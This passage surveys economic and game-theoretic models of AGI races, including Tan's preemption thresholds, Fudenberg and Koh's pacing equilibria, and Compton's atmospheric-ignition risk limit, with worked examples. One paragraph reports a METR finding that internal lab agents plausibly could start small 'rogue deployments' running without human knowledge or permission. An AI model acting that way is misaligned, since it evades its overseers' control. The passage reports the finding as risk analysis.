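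Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get rid of the reckless equilibrium in another way. Two states either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their technology as safe as possible. A paused state is slower but may still come first, in which case there is no catastrophe. So pausing alone lowers the overall risk. With two equal states, a loser that gets nothing and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give a paused state an 18 percent chance of beating one that races. What happens then depends on the cost of catastrophe, measured in multiples of a safe win:

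- Below 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria.
- Above 8.9, both states pause, whatever each expects of the other.

The two states can behave differently when one is well ahead. If its lead is twice the advantage that a state gains by racing, the leader pauses however large or small the loss from a catastrophe, since it will probably win anyway and hurrying would only endanger it. The trailing state races unless that loss is more than 3.9 times the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues call it "subversion" when only the trailing state races. The risk of catastrophe is then about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race, because the reckless state seldom wins.

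Each of these escapes works only if a contestant's restraint affects what happens after its rival has decided to race. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, assumes no such effect and predicts that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat worse. In the build-or-pause game, contestants race even if defeat is no worse than catastrophe, as long as pausing alone leaves the risk unchanged. Tan argues that the loss cancels out of the race for much the same reason.

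## Tan's deployment race and the claim that the size of the loss cancels out

Tan released the paper on preemption in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It describes two countries that are close to AGI and must decide when to deploy it. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy. The algebra is correct, but Tan compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys.

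### Leading, following and surviving

The first country to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. A safe AGI is worth V in total, and the follower eventually captures a share S of that. Deploying costs the leader I. With probability q the AGI causes a catastrophe, which costs each country D. Their expected payoffs are:

- (1 − S)(1 − q)V − qD − I for the leader
- S(1 − q)V − qD for the follower

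Both contain the term −qD, because waiting doesn't protect the follower from the leader's mistakes. The term therefore drops out when a country asks whether it would rather lead than follow. It would rather lead if V is above the preemption threshold:

I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − q)].

Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, the leader gains only if V is above the survival threshold:

(I + qD)/[(1 − S)(1 − q)].

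This is the lone actor's rule with a deployment cost added, solved for the prize instead of the risk. It rises with D, while the preemption threshold does not change with D.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the follower gets no share, and the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The last two columns of the table give the payoffs when V is 3.

| Shared loss D | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
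|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | −0.6 | −2 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | −18.6 | −20 |

Leading is better than following by 1.4 in every row. But when D is 10 or 100, the leader expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of values between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. Even the survival threshold is too low for the two countries taken together, since it includes only the leader's loss. A planner who counted both losses would wait until V reached 6.25 when D is 10, and 51.25 when D is 100.

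Tan finds that the suicide region widens as D grows, but only at the top, and no country in the model deploys because D is larger. A country facing a V of 3 deploys in all three rows of the table, but as D grows, its expected gain of 1.4 becomes an expected loss.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, works out when the region exists at all. The condition is

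D > IS/[(1 − 2S)q].

Any shared loss D above zero is enough if the follower gets nothing, but in the example D has to exceed 10 if the follower gets 40 percent of the value. Tan's version of the condition contains V, although neither threshold depends on it. When the follower gets nothing, Tan's version gives the loss at which a particular V falls into the region. For a V of 3, that loss is 7.

The probability of the loss still affects whether a country wants to lead, even though its size cancels out. A leader collects the prize only if the AGI is safe, so the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2 if the risk rises from 20 to 50 percent. At a V of 3, neither country wants to lead once the risk exceeds 67 percent. Tan predicts that "warning shots", accidents serious enough to frighten governments but not to end civilization, would do little to slow the race because they would mainly raise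 countries' estimates of D. But an accident might also convince countries that their systems are more likely to fail, which would make them less eager to deploy under Tan's own formulas.

### The saviour premium

So far both countries' systems have been equally dangerous. Now let the rival's system carry a risk r, while a country's own carries a risk q. If the follower gets no share, leading is better than following by

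(1 − q)V − I + D(r − q).

The shared loss again affects the incentive to deploy first. Tan calls its contribution, D(r − q), the "saviour premium", which is positive for a country that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Such a country wants to deploy first partly to keep its rival from deploying a more dangerous system, and this motive grows with the size of the catastrophe.

A small difference in safety is enough to make the size of the loss, D, matter. Suppose a country puts its own risk at 20 percent and its rival's at 25 percent, with a deployment cost of 1 as before. When D is 10, the country is willing to lead at any V above 0.625, half the earlier threshold. When D is 20, it will lead for any positive V. When D is 100, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing, because doing so would cut its expected loss from 25 to 20.

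A larger loss makes a country less willing to lead if it thinks its own deployment is riskier than its rival's. A country that puts its own risk at 25 percent and its rival's at 20 percent needs a V of at least 2 before it wants to lead when D is 10, and at least 8 when D is 100. If both countries judged the risks correctly, a larger loss would therefore make the safer country more willing to go first and the more dangerous one less willing, which is the better order if one of them is going to deploy anyway.

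When each country thinks it is the safer one, a larger D makes both more eager to lead, even though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan sees this pattern in AI companies and names Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who justify moving fast by their confidence in their own approach to safety. Tan links it to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, so the most optimistic of them determines whether it is taken. In a race, the most optimistic actor may well be the country that has most overestimated its own safety.

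Anyone who fears the catastrophe this much also has a strong reason to prefer that nobody deploys. In the example with a V of 3 and a D of 100, leading is worth −18.6 and letting the less careful rival lead is worth −25, but a world without AGI is worth 0. A larger loss raises the value of beating the rival, but it raises the value of an agreement that stops both by even more. The saviour's behaviour depends on whether it thinks such an agreement is possible.

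### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger D does deter. In the nuclear case, q is the chance that a first strike fails to disarm the enemy, and D is the damage from the enemy's retaliation. A country that does not strike keeps the status quo, which is worth about 0. Striking first is therefore worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

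(I + qD)/(1 − q).

With the numbers used above, the prize would have to exceed 3.75 when D is 10, and 26.25 when D is 100. These figures match the earlier ones because the formula is the survival threshold for a race in which the follower gets no share. The nuclear standoff and the AGI race have the same payoffs for acting, and differ only in what Tan assumes about waiting. He assumes that a country that waits gets peace in the standoff but faces a rival that deploys in the AGI race.

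Tan says the two cases differ because a country with nuclear weapons can retaliate, whereas a country that holds back from AGI has no comparable threat against a rival that deploys. As with Hunter Ash's similar argument, the reply is that inside the suicide region the rival already expects to lose by deploying, and deploys only because it expects the other country to.

Tan's formulas don't depend on the Lowy Institute article's assumption that states consider defeat worse than a likely catastrophe. When the follower gets no share of the prize, a country whose rival succeeds ends up with 0, the same as if nobody had deployed. It still prefers to lead because leading gives it a chance at the prize.

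### If both countries can wait

Tan's thresholds don't cover a country whose rival also waits. The calculations below extend the model to that case and are not Tan's own. Suppose that both countries can give up deployment for good, in which case each gets 0. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of leading. With a V of 3 and the other numbers as before, the payoffs are these:

| Country | Rival | Country's payoff when D is 10 | Country's payoff when D is 100 |
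|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Deploys | Waits | −0.6 | −18.6 |
| Waits | Deploys | −2 | −20 |
| Deploys | Deploys | −1.3 | −19.3 |

This case, like every other in the suicide region, is a stag hunt. V is below the survival threshold, so a country loses by deploying alone, but above the preemption threshold, so it would rather lead than follow. If D is below 7, a V of 3 is above the survival threshold, so a country gains by deploying even when its rival waits, and restraint is not an equilibrium.

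Seen this way, the wider region is partly good news. As D grows, situations in which both countries would certainly deploy become ones in which both might hold back. The countries also need less trust, as in the build-or-pause game. When D is 10, a country should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 54 percent likely to wait too. When D is 100, about 4 percent is enough.

Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in the model by Abraham and colleagues (RAND, 2025), which Tan cites, a large enough expected loss can sustain an agreement without any change in payoffs. In both models, the loss does not affect what a country does if its rival is already racing. The conclusions differ because Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that holds back.

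The United States and China sped up their AI development in 2024 and 2025, as experts were warning about extinction, and Tan regards this as consistent with the suicide region. It is, but governments would have behaved the same way if they had thought the risk was small or the prize large enough to pass the survival threshold, or if they had been in a stag hunt in which each expected the other to race.

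In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms, each of which can respond when the other stops. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it chooses to stop for good. It earns profits from what it has built, and the danger comes only from advancing the frontier. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

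If firms see each other's decisions immediately, firms that reason backwards from the future will end this race. At some point, one more step would add less to a firm's profits, in percentage terms, than to the chance of disaster, even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will not want to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium carries the technology past this point. But if firms learn of a stop slowly enough, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival reacts, and racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium.

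Progress in their model is gradual, so a firm that stops first usually loses little before its rival follows. In Tan's race, a single deployment decides the outcome, and a country that waits cannot respond afterwards. Tan's result is therefore more plausible if AGI arrives as one decisive system than if companies reach it through a long series of releases.

### When waiting cannot last

Countries may not be able to give up deployment for good. The value of AGI may grow until it passes the survival threshold. Deploying then becomes worthwhile even for a country whose rival would never deploy. If both countries expect this, each has a reason to deploy just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier than that moment.

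When D is 10, the survival threshold is 3.75. Once V reaches that level, both countries will try to deploy. The leader will get 0 and the follower −2, so each can expect −1. A country does better by deploying a little earlier, when V is 3.5, because it then leads for certain and gets −0.2. But its rival can work this out too. If both plan to deploy at 3.5, each would rather deploy at 3.25, and so on. If they can keep moving earlier in small enough steps, they end up deploying at the preemption threshold of 1.25, where leading and following are both worth −2. When D is 100, they end up at the same threshold for the same reason, and each expects to lose 20.

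Tan's conclusion holds in a race where both countries expect AGI to be deployed eventually and each can always act slightly sooner than the other. The competition eliminates the entire advantage of leading, and both countries would have been better off if AGI had been impossible.

A limit on what AGI can be worth could prevent this. Suppose everyone knows that V will never exceed 20. With a 20 percent risk and a D above 75, the survival threshold is higher than 20, so no country will ever want to deploy while its rival is waiting. The reasoning then has no final moment to start from, and waiting forever can be an equilibrium, so in this case, contrary to Tan's claim, a large loss can prevent deployment.

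Tan's model has no such limit. It treats V as economists often treat a share price, as a value that drifts and fluctuates and might reach any level. V may seem unlikely to pass a very high threshold when it is far below it, but passing looks nearly certain once V is just below, and that is enough to make a country want to move first. Safety research can also lower the threshold enough for V to reach it. If the risk fell to 1 percent, a country facing a D of 100 would gain from deploying alone at any V above about 2.

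Safety research has another effect, which favors restraint. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI rises with the time countries spend on research, quickly at first and then more slowly. But the two thresholds compare leading and following at the same moment, when the risk is the same for both. The loss no longer cancels out when a country compares deploying today with deploying later at a lower risk. Tan leaves the question of when it is best to deploy for future work.

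Suppose that the countries decide in rounds, V stays at 3, and one round of research lowers the risk from 20 to 19 percent. A country whose rival is waiting can lead now, or wait and have an even chance of leading in the next round. When D is 10, leading now is worth −0.6 and waiting is worth about −1.2, so the country deploys. When D is 100, leading now is worth −18.6 and waiting is worth about −18.3, so it waits. The decision changes when D is about 69, because the one-point drop in risk is then worth as much as having a certain lead instead of an even chance of one.

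How much this helps depends on how long a round lasts. If a country needs months to prepare a deployment, and its rival would notice the preparations, waiting a round may reduce the risk by a useful amount. If either could deploy within hours and without warning, waiting another round would hardly change the risk, and only an enormous loss would make waiting worthwhile.

Tan accepts that if monitoring shows a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about preemption and use the survival threshold instead, which does depend on D. However, Tan expects a rush to deploy once the rival gets close, because a country that sees this happening may deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid being preempted. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a rule for sharing the prize, and also suggests making whoever deploys an uncertified system liable for it.

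### When holding back lowers the danger

The cancellation also depends on the assumption that a country's restraint does nothing to reduce the risk. In Gan's model, a company that slows down removes some of the danger, so the shared loss partly deters companies from racing.

Gan's calibration, with three companies and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, shows how much this partial deterrence achieves. When all three are racing, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazard rates) by 0.083. If they were not competing for a prize, each company would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, even though it counts only its own share of the hazard, so they would slow down a great deal. They race anyway because delay lowers their chance of winning, and in this calibration that outweighs the part of the loss they take into account.

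### Racing for an AGI with negative expected value

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies also have some control over the danger. Each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

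Like the countries in Tan's suicide region, firms above the critical market size race for an AGI they expect to make them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

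A simple calculation, not the paper's own formula, illustrates how the number of firms can have this effect. Suppose the prize is 10, the shared loss is 10, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and each firm is equally likely to win. With two firms, the arrival of AGI is worth 0.8 × 10/2 − 0.2 × 10, or 2, to each. With four firms it is worth 0, and with five it is worth −0.4. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −2, so all five stay in. The outcome is worse in the full model, because the risk itself rises as the industry fragments.

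The five firms are not necessarily in a stag hunt. If the other four gave up, the last one could take the whole prize, and racing alone would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6. Each would therefore break an agreement to stop, even though they would all be better off keeping it. What they do, and whether they could stop, depends on the size of the loss:

| Shared loss D | Value of AGI to each of five firms | Would a firm race if the others stopped? |
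|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Positive | Yes |
| 8 to 40 | Negative | Yes |
| Above 40 | Negative | No |

A loss between 0.8 and 4 times the prize makes the race bad for everyone without making restraint stable. Only above 4 times the prize does the race become a stag hunt, and even then the firms need to trust each other to hold back. With two firms, the value of AGI turns negative only at a loss of 20, or twice the prize, but restraint still becomes stable only at 40, or four times the prize. Crowding therefore makes firms more likely to race toward something they don't want, without making it easier for them to stop.

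A firm in the full model can still influence its rivals by credibly committing to slower, safer development. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the others should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Tan's race, by contrast, a country that waits becomes the follower. The outcomes differ because firms in the full model choose how to divide their resources, so when one slows down, its rivals can spend more on safety.

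Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Restricting computing power to slow a dangerous race could increase the danger in an industry with only a few firms.

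The model could also explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that such requests can be self-interested, since a rule that binds every firm frees each one from the pressure to cut back on safety to keep up. In the example with five firms and a loss of 10, every firm would vote for a binding ban on the race but would join the race if there were no ban.

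## Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model: racing only, both outcomes, or restraint only

The five firms in the last example decide only once whether to race. Real companies can change speed at any time and can see, at least roughly, what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. The answer depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. The firms race if racing carries a low hazard rate, hold back if it carries a high one, and may do either in between.

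### How the game works

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its development so far. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. It rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can affect.

The risk depends on the frontier, which is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the risk is positive and never falls as the distance grows. If a pause begins with the frontier above the threshold, the risk therefore continues until the threshold catches up.

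At any moment before a disaster, a firm's profit is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β because otherwise the total discounted profits of two racing firms could be infinite.

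The main worked example sets α to 2, β to 1, r to 3 and g to 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. If the firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, one unit of time is 30 years.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two ways of playing. In the first, both firms race whatever happens. In the second, which they call pacing, tied firms at the threshold advance with it at speed g and run no risk. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger because it isn't moving the frontier. The leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile.

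Pacing requires both firms to know how far they can safely go. Unlike the players in Polborn's contest, the firms in this model always know this, and they can profit without taking any risk. Assuming that firms know the safe limit is optimistic for AI, where companies disagree about how dangerous their own models are.

### The two cutoffs

If both firms are at the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β), or 0.5, and they discount those profits at a rate of 3. Each firm's profit stream is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, times its current rate of profit. With a time unit of 30 years, that is 12 years of current profits.

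If the firms race, profits grow at α − β, or 1, until disaster strikes. In the example, the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as the firms move past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this changing hazard with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The effective hazard here is 0.9, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. Disaster is certain if the race never ends, and there is an 80 percent chance of it within the first unit of time.

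Both firms prefer restraint here, by 0.40 to 0.345. In general, they prefer it if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth each gets when both go at full speed. Below this cutoff, firms at the threshold cannot pace forever in equilibrium. Either one could race alone and do at least as well as if both raced, because its rival can do no more than keep up.

The second cutoff is (1 − g)α, the extra growth a firm gets from going at full speed when its rival's speed stays the same. Above this cutoff, racing no matter what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

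| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Restraint only |

The middle region exists because part of each firm's gain comes at the other's expense. Its width is (1 − g)β, which would be zero if firms did each other no harm. At a hazard of 0.9, below the threshold of 1.0, a firm would gain by racing ahead of a rival that always paced, so it holds back only because the rival would respond. Above 1.0, it would hold back even if the rival never responded, for the same reason that a lone actor declines to build when the risk is above its break-even point.

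In the middle region, firms can respond to a deviation with the grim trigger from the RAND model, which is credible here too because mutual racing is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a broad class of profit functions. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent restraint if and only if, at every capability level they would pass through, each firm values restraint at least as much as racing.

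### What a leader gains by slowing down alone

Suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival needs 0.2 units of time to catch up, and there is no risk during that time. The next table gives the leader's payoff for one effective hazard in each region. Fudenberg and Koh give the first two payoffs for a hazard of 0.9, and the others follow from their formulas.

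| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, but rival never does | Leader slows, then both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.408 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

If the leader slows briefly, it is permanently less capable than it would have been. Each unit of time at speed g lowers its later profits by a proportion of about (1 − g)α, but delays the race and the effective hazard that comes with it. At 1.2, the safe interval is worth more than the lost lead, even if the rival uses it to catch up and then resumes the race. This is why recklessness disappears above the upper cutoff.

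At 0.9, slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival eventually slows down too. The leader gains about 0.025 if the rival holds back and loses about 0.005 if it doesn't, so it should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to hold back once it catches up. This threshold is low because the leader can watch what the rival does and start racing again.

The trust required rises with the size of the lead, because the leader has more to give up and longer to wait. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would not slow down immediately even if it were sure its rival would join it later. In the 2013 race, a bigger lead led to more precaution because the leader only had to stay in front, but in this model the leader earns more the further ahead it is, so it loses by letting its rival draw level. Above the upper cutoff, the size of the lead no longer matters,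 and a leader at the threshold paces however far behind its rival is.

If two firms are tied, however, one firm slowing down does not reduce the risk, because the other immediately becomes the frontier. Mutual racing from a tie is therefore a Nash equilibrium at any hazard, much as full recklessness is in Polborn's contest however large the loss. Fudenberg and Koh rule it out at high hazards by requiring each firm's strategy to be a best reply in every situation that could arise, including those in which one firm has dropped back. A firm that drops back leaves its rival alone in front, and above the upper cutoff a leader at the threshold wants to slow down, so continuing to race would not be the rival's best reply.

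The same reasoning gives each firm some protection even when neither is committed to restraint. A firm can pause and rely on the leader's wish to survive, since a disaster would end both firms' profits. If g is above one half and r is above α, Fudenberg and Koh use this protection to derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning every equilibrium that passes the stricter test when strategies can depend on everything that has happened so far.

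### When no arrangement can stop the race

Below the lower cutoff, firms can't escape the race if they discount the future heavily enough, meaning that r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). Starting from a tie at the threshold, every firm then races forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if firms can use promises and punishments that depend on their whole history.

The proof uses the sum of the two firms' profits. Either firm can secure the payoff from joint racing by going at full speed, so together they must receive at least twice that amount. When the hazard is low and the discount rate is high, no other path gives the pair as much in total, so any agreement to slow down would leave at least one firm with less than it could get by racing.

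In the worked example, the right-hand side of the condition is 5, so a discount rate of 3 is too low for this result. A rate above 5 would be enough at any hazard below the lower cutoff. More patient firms may have other options. For hazards in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing at full speed, each waiting while the other develops. Each earns more than it would from pacing, but the frontier goes beyond the safety threshold, so firms that cooperate to raise profits won't necessarily choose the safe path.

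### Faster safety progress and more patient firms

Faster safety progress lets firms that keep to the threshold advance more quickly, so they lose less by showing restraint. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold. With the example's values of α and β, racing is the only outcome if g is below 0.1, both outcomes are possible if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and restraint is the only outcome if g is above 0.55.

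If the hazard rises with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the first effect, assuming the hazard doesn't rise faster and faster as the distance grows. But it can allow racing to remain an equilibrium. If the hazard is proportional to distance and the example's other numbers stay the same, racing is an equilibrium at every g below 1 as long as each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard. The example uses about 6.4 per unit.

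Safety research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold has the opposite effect. If it cut the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.45 without making the threshold rise any faster, two firms that had been pacing would start to race. Each would gain slightly, since racing would be worth 0.408 compared with 0.40 for restraint. The chance of an eventual disaster would rise from zero to 100%. Stafford and colleagues and Polborn found similar reversals, in which contestants offset a safety improvement by taking more risk.

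Patient firms are more inclined to hold back if the hazard rises during the race, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages. With the worked example's hazard path, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. At a rate of 2 it is 1.12, and restraint is the only possible outcome. At a rate of 7 it is 0.47, and only racing is possible. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the discount rate affects neither the effective hazard nor the cutoffs.

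### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately, but AI companies develop models internally before releasing them. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can then race for the length of the lag before its rival finds out. The rival can never close the resulting lead, because both firms race at full speed from that point.

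The lag matters only in the middle region, where restraint depends on the rival's response. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the worked example, assuming the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which restraint is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

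If a unit of time is 30 years, two racing firms' profits grow by only about 3 percent a year, far too slowly for today's AI industry. These lags would then run from 15 months to 18 years, which suggests that secrecy would rarely be a problem. If every rate in the example were thirty times as high, a unit would be one year and the lags would run from two weeks to seven months. Mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so short lags make restraint possible but don't guarantee it.

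The assumption that internal models pose no risk before release is doubtful. For the pilot described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent evaluator METR studied AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very robust. If hidden models are already dangerous, a secret race adds risk before anyone can respond to it.

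Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track their internal progress. In the pilot, METR got access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about the pace of progress. But a rival needs to know who is ahead and whether anyone has sped up, and the pilot was a poor source for that. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies' capabilities. Each company could approve or withhold its non-public information, and could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it.

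Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes a form of disclosure closer to what Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as serving customers, safety research and developing new capabilities, and an independent auditor would verify the reports. A company that started to race would have to move computing power into capability research, and this shift could appear in its reports well before it released a more capable AI system. More frequent reporting would shorten the lag further.

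Better detection can also make firms hesitate to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot resume once they stop and that suspect their rival may never stop. Faster detection reassures a firm that if it stops, its rival will soon notice. But it also means that a firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough. A firm that can resume development, as in the later model, risks less by slowing down before its rival does.

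Even full visibility may not lead rivals to match one company's restraint. In Gan's model, each company commits a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. If one company cuts its share to the level that a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only part of the way. They slow to the pace under that rule if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, because then nobody can get ahead and each company's research moves the whole industry closer to danger. Publishing findings goes much further than revealing how capable a model is, and immediate publication by every company is an ideal case, since real companies publish late and keep some research private.

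### Where the size of the loss comes in

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no separate parameter for the shared loss. In a disaster, a firm loses its future profits and nothing else, so its loss always equals what it would otherwise have earned. If profits were ten times as large, the loss would be too, and neither firm would behave differently. The threat of disaster affects behavior only through how likely the disaster is and how much the firms value the future. Two firms that cared only about profits and had an effective hazard below the lower cutoff would race even if the disaster killed everyone.

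Fudenberg and Koh don't calculate how much counting social losses would favor restraint, but a small extension of their formulas gives a rough estimate. Suppose that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and that in a disaster each firm loses an additional amount K, measured in multiples of the value of its future profits under permanent restraint. For simplicity, this extra loss grows in proportion to the firm's profits. The other numbers come from the worked example.

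| Hazard | K needed before restraint is an equilibrium | K above which racing is no longer one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 49 | 82.5 |

At any positive hazard, a large enough loss from disaster leaves restraint as the only outcome. The less likely the disaster, the larger that loss has to be, roughly in inverse proportion. A firm that is ahead in this model can reduce the danger by holding back alone, at least for a while, unlike a player in the build-or-pause game or the RAND model. The more the firm stands to lose in a disaster, the more valuable that safe interval is to it.

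## Losses as large as extinction

In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan transcribes an interview with the physicist Hans Bethe about a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942. At the meeting, Edward Teller raised his worry that the atmosphere might ignite, with pairs of nitrogen nuclei reacting and releasing enough energy to set off further reactions. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

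Compton at first preferred Nazi rule to any chance of ending mankind, but later reportedly accepted a chance of up to about three in a million. That limit implies that extinction would be a loss about 333,000 times as large as the prize of an American victory instead of a Nazi one.

The first statement is in Compton's 1956 memoir. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) cites Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for another of his demands, that nobody must ever make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that the air and sea were safe. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of that interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes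 that Compton apparently never corrected her, and infers that he did give the number. The figure has also changed in retelling, and Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, which would make the loss three million times the prize.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe as saying that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Polborn agrees that any one model of the explosion gives a probability of either 0 or 1, but adds that the physicists might have chosen the wrong model. He suggests that a realistic estimate was perhaps 1 percent, far more than Compton would accept. To stay within Compton's limit, the physicists would have had to be 99.9997 percent sure that their calculation was right. Such doubts matter more to the decision, relative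 to the calculation's result, as the possible loss grows.

Compton's limit also makes sense only if American restraint would have made the world safer. A German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere too, so if Germany was certain to build one, holding back would have saved nobody. If he thought that Germany had an even chance of building an equally dangerous bomb, and would win with or without it if America held back, his limit implies a loss of about 667,000 times the prize.

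According to Nautilus, Germany's atomic bomb project languished because its scientists doubted that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war. So although Albert Speer recalled Hitler's unease, Germany is not a clear case either of a government giving up a weapon for fear of ending the world.

### Letting the loss grow

Compton's ratio is far larger than any tested in the models so far. The next table shows what happens in each model as the shared loss grows without limit and everything else stays the same.

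| Model | Effect of an ever larger loss | Recklessness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Break-even risk falls to zero | None |
| 2013 race, nobody's capability known | Complete precaution | None |
| 2013 race, only own capability known | Safety rises only to the team's capability | With two teams and a µ of 0.5, a 67% risk |
| 2013 race, everyone's capability known | Complete precaution if anyone is ahead | No precaution in a dead heat |
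| Stafford and colleagues | States wait until the technology is safe | In the worked example for tied states, none above 209 times the prize |
| RAND model and build-or-pause game | Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium | Mutual racing is still an equilibrium |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Both states pause | None |
| Polborn | Risk in the safest equilibrium falls to zero | Full recklessness is still an equilibrium |
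| Tan | Survival threshold rises without limit | Preemption threshold does not move |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with an added loss | Restraint is the only outcome at any positive hazard | None |

Recklessness survives where a contestant that holds back alone leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, or nearly so.

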